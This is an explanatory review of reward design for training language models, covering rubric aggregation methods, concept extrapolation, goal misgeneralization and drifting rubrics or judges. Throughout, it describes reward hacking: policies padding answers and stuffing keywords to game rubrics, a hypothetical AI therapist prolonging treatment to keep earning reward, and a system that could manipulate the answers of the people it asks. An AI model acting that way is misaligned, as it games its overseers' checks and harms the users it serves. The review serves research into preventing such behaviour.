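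Each group also ends with a failure clause, which describes something that voids the whole group regardless of what else the answer contains. For the chest-pain question, it might say that the group fails if the advice to call an ambulance comes after a long explanation, which no ordinary criterion in that rubric forbids. If the rubric instead deducted points from a sum, an answer could offset the deduction by adding more material.

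A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph once, before training. The judge then gives one verdict on the whole paragraph, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. ProRubric therefore changes the rubric's wording as well as its arithmetic. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained policies on groups that kept the original criteria word for word.

### Editing answers before training

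A developer can check what a reward encourages before training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and measured the change in reward on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
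| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Assuming the effects add, an answer that drops its key recommendation but names one more item scores about 6 points higher under the sum. Grouping removes most of the reward for naming items, and ProRubric also penalizes the needless test.

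But neither grouped reward does much to protect the key recommendation. In theory, deleting it should remove all of a group's credit, but the untrained model's answers probably seldom completed those groups, which would leave little credit to lose.

### How much the grouping recovered

The medical results for the different aggregation rules were as follows:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
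|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is the best evidence that adding up the criteria contributes to the problem.

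The experiments are weaker evidence for ProRubric's particular rule. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and failure clauses made a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. A single overall mark, which had also done best for Gunjal and colleagues, matched ProRubric without any grouping or rewriting. At 8 billion parameters it scored slightly higher on appropriateness (47.6 against 45.8). The only thing the successful rules share is that they don't reward each criterion separately. ProRubric's advantage over the overall mark is that a developer can still see which group failed.

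ProRubric also leaves appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. One reason is that it adds up the groups, so passing one can still make up for failing another. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the four groups have weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails the emergency group but passes the others still gets 174 out of 233, or 75 per cent. The ProRubric policy's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, not much shorter than the 11,700 of the policy trained on the sum.

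A light KL penalty helped ProRubric much more than it helped the sum. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ProRubric policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, and its answers were less than half as long as those of the policy trained on the sum.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and sets the whole content score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. The long chest-pain answer would score zero for content under that rule, however many symptoms it listed. But one mistaken verdict can also erase the reward for a good answer.

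### Outside medicine

For other subjects, the researchers used four general criteria: answer the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed the average score, with medicine included for comparison:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
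| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under a sum, for reasons the researchers don't know, so a sum doesn't always make answers worse. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewriting evidently mattered there. ProRubric did worse than the sum on ResearchQA, where a good answer may need to list every relevant method or finding.

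No clinician rated the trained policies' answers. On existing HealthBench answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but it did noticeably worse on criteria about complex responses. When judging without a rubric, the models disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved the medical answers. Among comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 80 per cent of the time.

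### When one part of the score falls

A rising total can also hide a decline within the rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub prompts and had GPT-5.4 sort the chat criteria into five categories: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The communication style score stalled as the total rose.

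Good answers tend to score well in several categories at once, which can mask a decline in one of them. Xia and colleagues therefore processed the categories in order and subtracted from each score the part that could be predicted from the earlier categories. The remaining scores for style and factual reliability fell clearly during training. The score on criteria about conciseness, which make up a third of the style category's weight, fell even without this adjustment. The policy was listing irrelevant or redundant content to meet more of the other criteria. Xia and colleagues call this pattern intra-rubric reward divergence and attribute it to two faults in the rubrics.

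One problem is that categories with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the total, so a policy can gain by sacrificing the others. Trying to correct this by scoring each category separately and averaging the scores equally made the results worse. Suppose scores for factual reliability, which has many criteria, typically differ from their average by 0.1. Style has a single yes-or-no criterion that half the answers meet, so its scores differ from their average by 0.5. Style then has about five times as much influence on the combined score.

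Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA) corrects for this. For each category, it subtracts the average score among answers to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Both of the typical differences in the example become 1, and only then does FRDA average the categories. The table gives average test scores late in training, when reward hacking usually appears. Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult chat requests:

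| Reward | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Equal averaging without the correction scored only 64.8 on Arena-Hard. FRDA raised the total rubric score about as fast as the weighted sum, so its better results don't come from slower training. But FRDA still averages the categories, so very good content can make up for poor style.

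Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equalising the influence of individual criteria can also amplify noise. When a judge gives continuous scores, it separates good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others, so equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Using the true labels to equalise the margins lowered the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because dividing by a small margin magnifies the judge's errors. Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute.

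The other fault is that rubrics leave out categories. Each prompt's rubric covers only two to five, and reweighting cannot restore a missing one. To address this, Xia and colleagues propose Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), which adds the score of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model as one more category, after subtracting the part that the rubric's categories predict. The remainder should reflect qualities that people care about but the rubric omits.

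RSDC scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.1 for adding the two rewards. But the Bradley-Terry model scored 77.1 without any rubric, almost 10 points above the weighted sum. For chat, at least, most of the gain came from the Bradley-Terry reward, a single number learned from comparisons. Xia and colleagues didn't test RSDC in medicine or science, where they had no suitable preference model.

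### Other tests of the sum

Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets another one first. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, map these dependencies for each rubric and reduce the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is probably unmet. The criterion keeps 20 per cent of its credit if a strong prerequisite fails and 60 per cent if a weak one fails.

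With the same criteria and judge, this raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6. Removing all the credit lowered the average to 64.0, which suggests that strict gates discard too much credit when judges make mistakes. When Lv and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into the criteria but still added up the scores, the average was 69.9, so clearer wording alone produced more than half of the gain.

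Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found little difference between four ways of combining the same criteria and verdicts. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed between 71.3 and 73.3 per cent with both judges they tried. This doesn't contradict the ProRubric experiments, because all four methods were weighted sums and were tested only on existing answers. Two rules may rank existing answers equally well and still lead a policy to write very different ones.

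### Missing criteria, uneven coverage or the sum

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to missing criteria, on correlational evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a more direct test. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, asking the answer to be direct, stay within the scope of the question and suit the person asking:

| Reward | Appropriateness, original rubric | Appropriateness, one criterion added |
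|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

When the criteria were summed, adding the extra criterion helped almost as much as grouping the original criteria did, and coverage didn't fall. But the extra criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the improvement may overstate what a developer could achieve without knowing the test in advance.

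Uneven coverage is a less convincing explanation for the medical results. Medicine had the most balanced rubrics of the three subjects that Xia and colleagues studied, and FRDA did no better there than Rubric Dropout. Yet appropriateness fell furthest in medicine in the ProRubric experiments, which used medical prompts from the same collection. Imbalance seems more important in chat and science, where FRDA gained most.

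Missing criteria and the sum probably combine to encourage padding. Few criteria penalise it, and the sum adds points for almost every item it contains. The added criterion addresses the first problem and grouping addresses the second, which would explain why their benefits nearly add up. Separately they raised appropriateness by 8.2 and 10.8 points, and together by 17.1. Even with both changes, the policy remained 11 points below the untrained model.

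## Splitting a category the reward was learned on: concept extrapolation

A developer who knows which criterion a rubric lacks can add it. But a reward based on a familiar quality, such as happiness, can also fail because that quality turns out to be several things. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, calls this problem model splintering. His remedy is concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes as taking a concept or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general context.

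### When a concept comes apart

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong argues that most everyday labels stand for bundles of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to smile, call themselves happy in surveys and have certain chemicals in their brains. But someone with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" endlessly. Armstrong would say that a person who can't form new memories can be happy and that the program can't, though he regards both as judgement calls.

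Such decisions matter more when a definition is used as a reward than when it appears in a dictionary. If the definition leaves out people with amnesia, a system trained on it can sacrifice their happiness to other goals without losing reward.

His main example is a system that earns reward when a user clicks "I'm happy with that interaction" in a survey. In the training data, the users who click also smile. Later, some smiling users leave before the survey and some bored users click at random, and the training data don't show whether the reward was for the smile or the click.

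Sometimes the rewarded features have never occurred together. A system that works as both police officer and social worker might earn reward for enforcing the law in some cases and for making people happy in others, with no guidance for a case where it can't do both. A system can also cause the split itself. Rewarding it for enforcing the law makes sense while the law is fixed, but not once the system is powerful enough to influence the law.

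Some concepts survive these changes well. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong traces a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote that phrase did not intend. Other concepts split. The old idea of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

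### Smiling and contentment

Suppose a developer trains a companion chatbot to make people happy. In every labelled conversation, the user either smiled and felt content (1 for each) or did neither (0 for each). Then the reward

$$R_w = w \times \text{smiling} + (1-w) \times \text{contentment}$$

fits the labels perfectly for any $w$ from 0 to 1. When two attribute ratings correlate at 0.95, a large enough dataset can still separate their effects. Here the correlation is perfect, and a million more conversations like these would add nothing.

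After training, the chatbot meets a lonely man and has three ways to respond. The table gives the chance that he smiles, the chance that he ends up content, and the expected reward under two values of $w$:

| Response | Smiling | Contentment | Reward, $w=0.9$ | Reward, $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Talk about what troubles him | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Do some of each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

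A policy trained with $w = 0.9$ tells jokes, and one trained with $w = 0.1$ talks about his troubles. The developer couldn't have predicted this by testing the two rewards on more conversations of the original kind, because both would have scored perfectly.

One further label can determine $w$. The reward for a conversation in which the user laughed but felt no better is exactly $w$, so if the developer marks it 0, only contentment counts. A comparison gives only a bound on $w$. If a rater prefers the serious talk to the jokes, $w$ is below 0.5, but this doesn't establish whether the serious talk beats the mixed response, which requires $w$ to be below 0.4.

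Even an exact label of 0 identifies the reward only if we assume the reward is a weighted sum. The label also fits a reward that multiplies smiling by contentment, so that a user must have both. The weighted sum and the product give different scores to a contented user who can't smile, and choosing between them would require a second label.

### Choosing among the candidates

Armstrong would have a system generate several candidate rewards, favouring simple ones that match the labels, and then check how badly they conflict. It could compare the best it can do for each candidate separately with the best it can do for a mixture of them. If candidate $R_i$ has weight $p_i$, and $V(R)$ is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve under $R$, one such measure is

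$$\sum_i p_i V(R_i) - V\left(\sum_i p_i R_i\right)$$

The measure is never negative, because no policy can score higher on a candidate than the policy specialised for it. In the training conversations, the same behaviour scores 1 under both the $w = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$ candidates, so the measure is 0. For the lonely man, specialised policies can score 0.9 on each candidate, but the best score on an even mixture of the candidates is only 0.6, so the measure is 0.3. Above some threshold, the system should stop relying on one interpretation.

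It could then ask people, ideally about a case that separates the candidates, such as the user who laughed but felt no better. Or it could consult people's higher-order preferences, meaning their views about what their values should be like. For example, people care about happiness as an inner state, which favours contentment over smiling.

The remaining option is to combine the candidate scores cautiously, for example by using a smoothed version of the lowest one. The plain minimum gives the jokes and the serious talk 0.1 each and the mixed response 0.6, so the system would mix jokes with serious talk. As with the three medical chatbots, using the minimum can lead to a compromise that would not be chosen using an average.

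Asking people questions becomes unreliable when a system can predict their answers, because it can then choose the question that leads to the reward it seeks. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests giving the system labelled examples of manipulative and honest questions. A commenter on the post adds that the part of the system that chooses questions could have different goals from the part that makes other decisions. But Armstrong accepts that a capable enough system could also steer people's answers about what counts as manipulation. It would then have to extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution, but this is not a worked-out method.

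In the AXRP interview, he calls asking a human a "practical stopgap" and says a bigger challenge is getting the system to consider the right candidate at all. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the best-fitting candidate will always be "more videos like these". He thinks most of the problem is solved once the system also considers "more people who are actually happy".

### Candidates that reverse without warning

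Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that new ways for a concept to split appear every day. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps growing to new lengths. The data therefore fit both "make people content" and "make people content until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then make them miserable". Averaging the two gives zero, so the system would stop pursuing contentment.

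Armstrong replied that we already ignore such possibilities when we predict the physical world, where nobody expects grass to turn blue on a particular date. None of our other values reverse for no reason, and most people would say they don't want this one to. He also thought that odd candidates would tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses there is another that is twice as strong.

Whether the candidates cancel out depends on their weights and the rule for combining them. Suppose contentment is worth 1 under the ordinary candidate, −1 under the reversed one and 2 under the doubled one. With equal weights, the average is 2/3, so the system still pursues contentment. But if the system uses the minimum, which is −1, the single reversed candidate makes contentment look harmful. Taking the minimum is more cautious, but it depends more on someone removing the absurd candidates first.

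When Filan asked how to program this, Armstrong proposed a score that combines simplicity, the absence of random reversals and agreement with people's higher-order preferences. He accepted that designers might code some of these judgements by hand. He also called the cautious mixture a placeholder that doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, such as when one candidate rewards suffering and another rewards human flourishing.

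### Happy faces and a misplaced coin

Aligned AI turned the problem into an image test, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and all the other faces have "SAD". In some of the unlabelled photographs, the word doesn't match the expression. An algorithm must learn two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, although no label distinguishes them.

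The unlabelled images show which features can vary separately. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both digits are 0 or both are 1. Any one of hundreds of small curves would be enough to classify them. An unlabelled image of a 0 above a 1 shows that the algorithm should treat the top and bottom digits as separate candidates.

DivDis, an earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), also learns several different classifiers that all fit the labelled data. On the face test, it works best when about half the unlabelled images are mismatched. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 with only 10 per cent mismatched, on a scale where 1 is perfect and mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

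A commenter objected that the benchmark looked like ordinary clustering. An algorithm could sort the photographs into four groups by appearance, use the labels to identify two of them, and pair these with the other two in both possible ways. Participants in the discussion also regarded cropping each picture into face and text as cheating, because it uses human knowledge of the features. The same commenter said that anyone buying a safety product would want its engineers to use that knowledge. The team answered that the benchmark is a toy version of a monitoring tool, which would help those engineers when features separate unexpectedly.

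The next example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player earns reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places.

Their own agent, ACE, also explored 50 of the new levels without reward. Their algorithm used what ACE had seen to produce two candidate rewards, one for each goal. A person could then choose the right one by looking at one picture for each. ACE trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels on the chosen reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and maximised the average of the two candidates.

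| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this more than a fourfold improvement, but that compares each agent's margin over the one that always moves right (16.2 points against 3.6). ACE also practised in the new levels and the standard agent didn't, which may explain some of its lead. ACE did learn something about the goal, since it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had passed and ignored. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.

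Varying the training data can also solve the CoinRun problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Varying the data this way requires a developer to foresee which features will separate. Concept extrapolation would be most valuable when nobody has foreseen this, but in both of Aligned AI's tests the designers knew in advance which two features would separate.

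### Reward models after the features separate

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) later tested the same weakness in reward models for text in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to pick the winner of each comparison. They then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on the results of these comparisons, without the scores.

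The researchers varied how strongly the two qualities correlated in training. They tested each model on similar answers, and on answers where the correlation was negative:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, similar answers | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar answers would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom. On the answers where the qualities separate, it falls by 6.7 points, which leaves it not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback collection is 0.63, so the third row is closest to ordinary practice.

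Giving each objective its own output doesn't solve the problem if the training data never separate the objectives. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which ordinary requests came with judgements of helpfulness, and prompts designed to provoke harm came with judgements of harmlessness. They tested the models on the opposite pairings, using synthetic labels. All three models, including one with separate outputs, scored just below 55 per cent. Separate outputs did help once the training data included some opposite pairings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting examples in which the features vary separately, instead of relying on the conversations users happen to produce.

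*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people give reasons for their preferences. In unfamiliar versions of two simulated robot tasks, a plain Bradley-Terry model was right 54 per cent of the time about picking up objects and 83 per cent about placing them. Training such models on more comparisons barely helped, because the extra data mostly strengthened their reliance on misleading features. The model trained with reasons benefited more from the extra data.

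A policy can also cause the separation, as Armstrong warned. *CoRe* (2026) examines a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. The generator came to produce videos unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model gave them uniformly high scores.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

A developer who decides that contentment is the real goal may still want to reward smiles, since they are quick and visible signs of progress. This usually changes which policy is best, but there is a safe way to do it. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell consider tasks that pay reward step by step. They give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

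$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount applied to future rewards. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

as long as the potentials are bounded. Each later state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the policy enters the state, and once with a minus sign at the next step, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy's total from a given start shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus based only on the current step will change the best policy in some environment.

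Suppose a smiling user has a potential of 10, an unsmiling one has 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The chatbot gains 9 when a smile begins, loses 1 for each further step that it lasts, and loses 10 when it ends. The discounted rewards for a smile that lasts one step add up to $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, and those for a smile that lasts forever also add up to 0. A flat bonus of 10 for every smiling step would instead reward the chatbot for keeping people smiling whether or not they were content.

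Developers have less freedom under the theorem when a reward model scores only finished answers, because the potential must be zero once the answer ends. Otherwise it would count towards the total. Shaping can give the policy credit earlier in the answer, but it can't change how finished answers rank. Moving $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9 does change the ranking, so the theorem doesn't cover that change.

### Rewarding a stepping stone as if it were the goal

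"Good" can be split into what is good as an end and what is good as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

They distinguish the reward of a state, meaning how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards it is likely to lead to. A learned reward $\hat r$ confuses the two to degree $\kappa$ if, apart from its scale and zero point,

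$$\hat r = (1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa\,V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value under the best policy.

Their main example has three states. A waiting state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has only a small probability of succeeding at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1 and where it can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state.

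Take a goal worth 20 and a 1-in-15 chance of leaving the waiting state. The best policy always moves on, and each cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.12 per step. The stepping stone has a high value, 16.8 more than the waiting state, because the goal comes next. Now let the learned reward consist of 85 per cent true reward and 15 per cent value, with the waiting state's value set to 0. Staying on the stepping stone earns

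$$0.85 \times (-1) + 0.15 \times 16.8 \approx 1.67$$

per step, while completing the cycle earns only 1.26. The trained policy therefore stays there for ever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the goal were worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving were 1 in 1,000, about 0.2 per cent of value in the mixture would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

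The harm comes from rewarding the agent at every step for the state it is in. Using value as a potential would have been harmless, because the agent would gain reward for reaching the stepping stone, lose it again later in the cycle, and get no bonus for staying put.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion because raters look ahead. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A fitting method that assumes she judged only what happened during the clips will count that promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues show that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the model learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

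They see signs of this in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A policy trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, trained to prefer transcripts in which patients resist a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient stops coming and provides no more reward, so the therapist might indefinitely repeat a one-minute exercise in resisting the compulsion.

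The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition to be too strict for most real reward models. A reward that would be safe if learned exactly may still fail when learned approximately. They cite a 2024 study in which Knox and colleagues examined rewards based on how much worse an action is than the best one available. In theory, such a reward preserves the best policies, but policies trained on learned approximations of it did poorly.

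## Rewriting the criteria: revised rubrics and shifts in what they favour

A developer who finds that a reward favours the wrong answers can change the reward and continue training. Rubrics make this easy because their criteria are ordinary sentences that a language model can rewrite between training steps. But every rewrite can change which answers the judge prefers, including on questions nobody has checked.

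### Why a fixed rubric falls behind

Whoever writes a rubric before training has to guess how the policy will behave later. The chest-pain rubric has no criterion against burying the advice to call an ambulance under a page of explanation, and this gap matters only once the policy has learned that extra material earns points. Other criteria stop affecting training once every answer meets them. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group mention a possible heart attack, the criterion for mentioning it raises all 16 rewards equally.

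People also change their criteria as they grade a model's answers, which Shankar and colleagues described in 2024 as criteria drift. This isn't necessarily a fault, since someone may discover what she wants from a condolence letter only after reading several bad ones. The first version of a rubric is therefore not always the best statement of the original objective.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, describe two systems from 2025 that revise their criteria during training. Online Rubrics Elicitation derives new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with reference answers. If the policy now lists twelve symptoms where the reference lists three, the comparison can produce a criterion about length that nobody thought of at the start. DR Tulu, which trains agents for long research tasks, selects the criteria that best distinguish the answers in the current batch. Wu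 and colleagues object that such methods use only the latest evidence, so they can't detect whether a problem has come back or an earlier edit failed to fix it.

### Revision with a memory

Their own system, AMARIS, keeps a record of the whole training run. At each step, a language model reads the policy's answers alongside the rubric. It reports any signs of reward hacking, whether the rubric encouraged them, and what the policy should learn next. Another model condenses these reports into a summary of the step. The system then looks up the last four summaries and searches older records for similar problems and rubric edits. It adds, rewords, deletes, merges, splits or reweights criteria. Training continues while the rubric is being revised, using a version at most one behind the latest.

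Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four kinds of rubric, keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 35.0 on GPQA-Diamond and 22.7 on HealthBench.

| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final AMARIS rubric, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
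| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Revising the rubric with memory added about 2 points, while revising it without memory barely helped. But freezing the final rubric and training on it from the start did almost as well. The remaining difference of 0.3 on GPQA-Diamond means little, because repeated tests of a single trained policy varied by about a point. So most of the benefit seems to come from having better criteria rather than from changing them during training. This helps developers who are worried about drift, because they can test a frozen rubric once instead of testing a changing one at every step.

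Over three training runs, just over half of the rubric updates in the first 80 steps were mainly meant to stop bad behaviour. In the last 80 steps, three quarters mainly kept the rubric stable. Padding was the most common target at first but was rarely targeted by the end. Keyword stuffing, where the policy inserts relevant terms without using them in its reasoning, became a less frequent target and then partly returned. These counts come from the system's own summaries, so they show what it tried to correct, not how often the policy misbehaved.

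### When the wording changes

A reward based on criteria can shift in three ways. The text of the criteria can change, the judge can start to interpret the same text differently, or the judge can keep reaching the right verdicts for worse reasons.

EvoLM is a system that rewrites its own rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report that its criteria began as vague instructions such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and became specific, such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". EvoLM favours rubrics that lead a frozen judge to score preferred answers clearly higher than the others. Because the judge doesn't change, any change in its scores for the same answers must come from the rubric's wording, apart from random variation.

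The specific criterion is easier to apply, which probably helps a small judge most, but it also favours different answers. A solution with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line might earn some credit for mathematical accuracy but none when the criterion requires the answer 144, while a solution that reaches 144 by luck may now pass. If the reference answer is wrong, the new criterion will consistently reward the error.

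### When the judge reads the same words differently

Comparing two versions of a rubric reveals a change of wording, but not a change in how the judge applies it. A judge that trains alongside the policy may gradually come to accept any confident statement as "accurate", for example. Shan and Shao propose measuring such changes by having the judge score the same set of answers throughout training:

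$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}\left(s_t(c_k, x, y),\; s_0(c_k, x, y)\right)$$

Here $s_t(c_k, x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$ at training step $t$, and $s_0$ is the score at the start. The correlation is taken over the whole set of answers, and a large enough fall in it would prompt a human audit or a new rubric. Shan and Shao only propose this measure and say that it still needs to be validated.

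The drift measure doesn't show whether a change in ranking is an improvement, and it misses score changes that leave the ranking the same. Suppose the judge ranks five answers and later swaps the top two. Spearman's rank correlation falls to 0.9, so the drift is 0.1, whether the swap corrected a mistake or introduced one. If the judge instead becomes more lenient and adds a point to every answer, the correlation stays at 1 and the drift is 0.

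The formula also covers less than the survey's account of drift. Shan and Shao give three causes: the policy starts producing different kinds of answers, the policy learns to satisfy a criterion's wording without meeting its intent, or the judge itself changes. Only a change in the judge would affect the measure, because a frozen judge would give a fixed set of answers much the same scores. The survey also cites EvoLM as direct evidence that a criterion's meaning can shift while its wording stays the same, but EvoLM rewrites the wording. Shan and Shao class this kind of drift as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

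### When the verdicts stay right and the reasons don't

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a judge's reasons can change. The paper trains a judge to explain itself before choosing between two answers. The judge lists the differences between the answers, marks each one as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria for that pair, and then applies the criteria to both answers.

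After supervised training, Chen and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning in several versions. One rewarded only correct verdicts, while the full RightDiff method also rewarded good reasons. They tested the judges on comparisons from HelpSteer3, where human annotators had agreed on the winner:

| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons recovered | Correct verdicts without matching reasons |
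|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate, but the judge recovered far fewer of the reasons behind the human preferences and was right for the wrong reasons about twice as often. This happens because every correct verdict earns the same reward, whether the judge spotted a factual error or simply picked the longer answer. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen the small improvement and missed these problems.

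Worse reasons eventually lead to worse verdicts on harder comparisons. On RewardBench, the score of the judge rewarded only for its verdicts rose from 84.2 to 85.4. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can resist misleading differences in style, its score fell from 73.5 to 71.8. As with smiling and contentment, a shortcut does no visible harm until the two features stop occurring together.

The RightDiff reward multiplies the verdict by a score for the reasons:

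$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] \times \frac{1}{K} \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

$K$ is the number of reference reasons, and $s_{ij}$ measures from 0 to 1 how well the judge's claim $i$ matches reference reason $j$. Suppose the judge matches one of three reference reasons at 0.9 and another at 0.6, but misses the third. It scores 0.5 if it picks the right answer and 0 otherwise.

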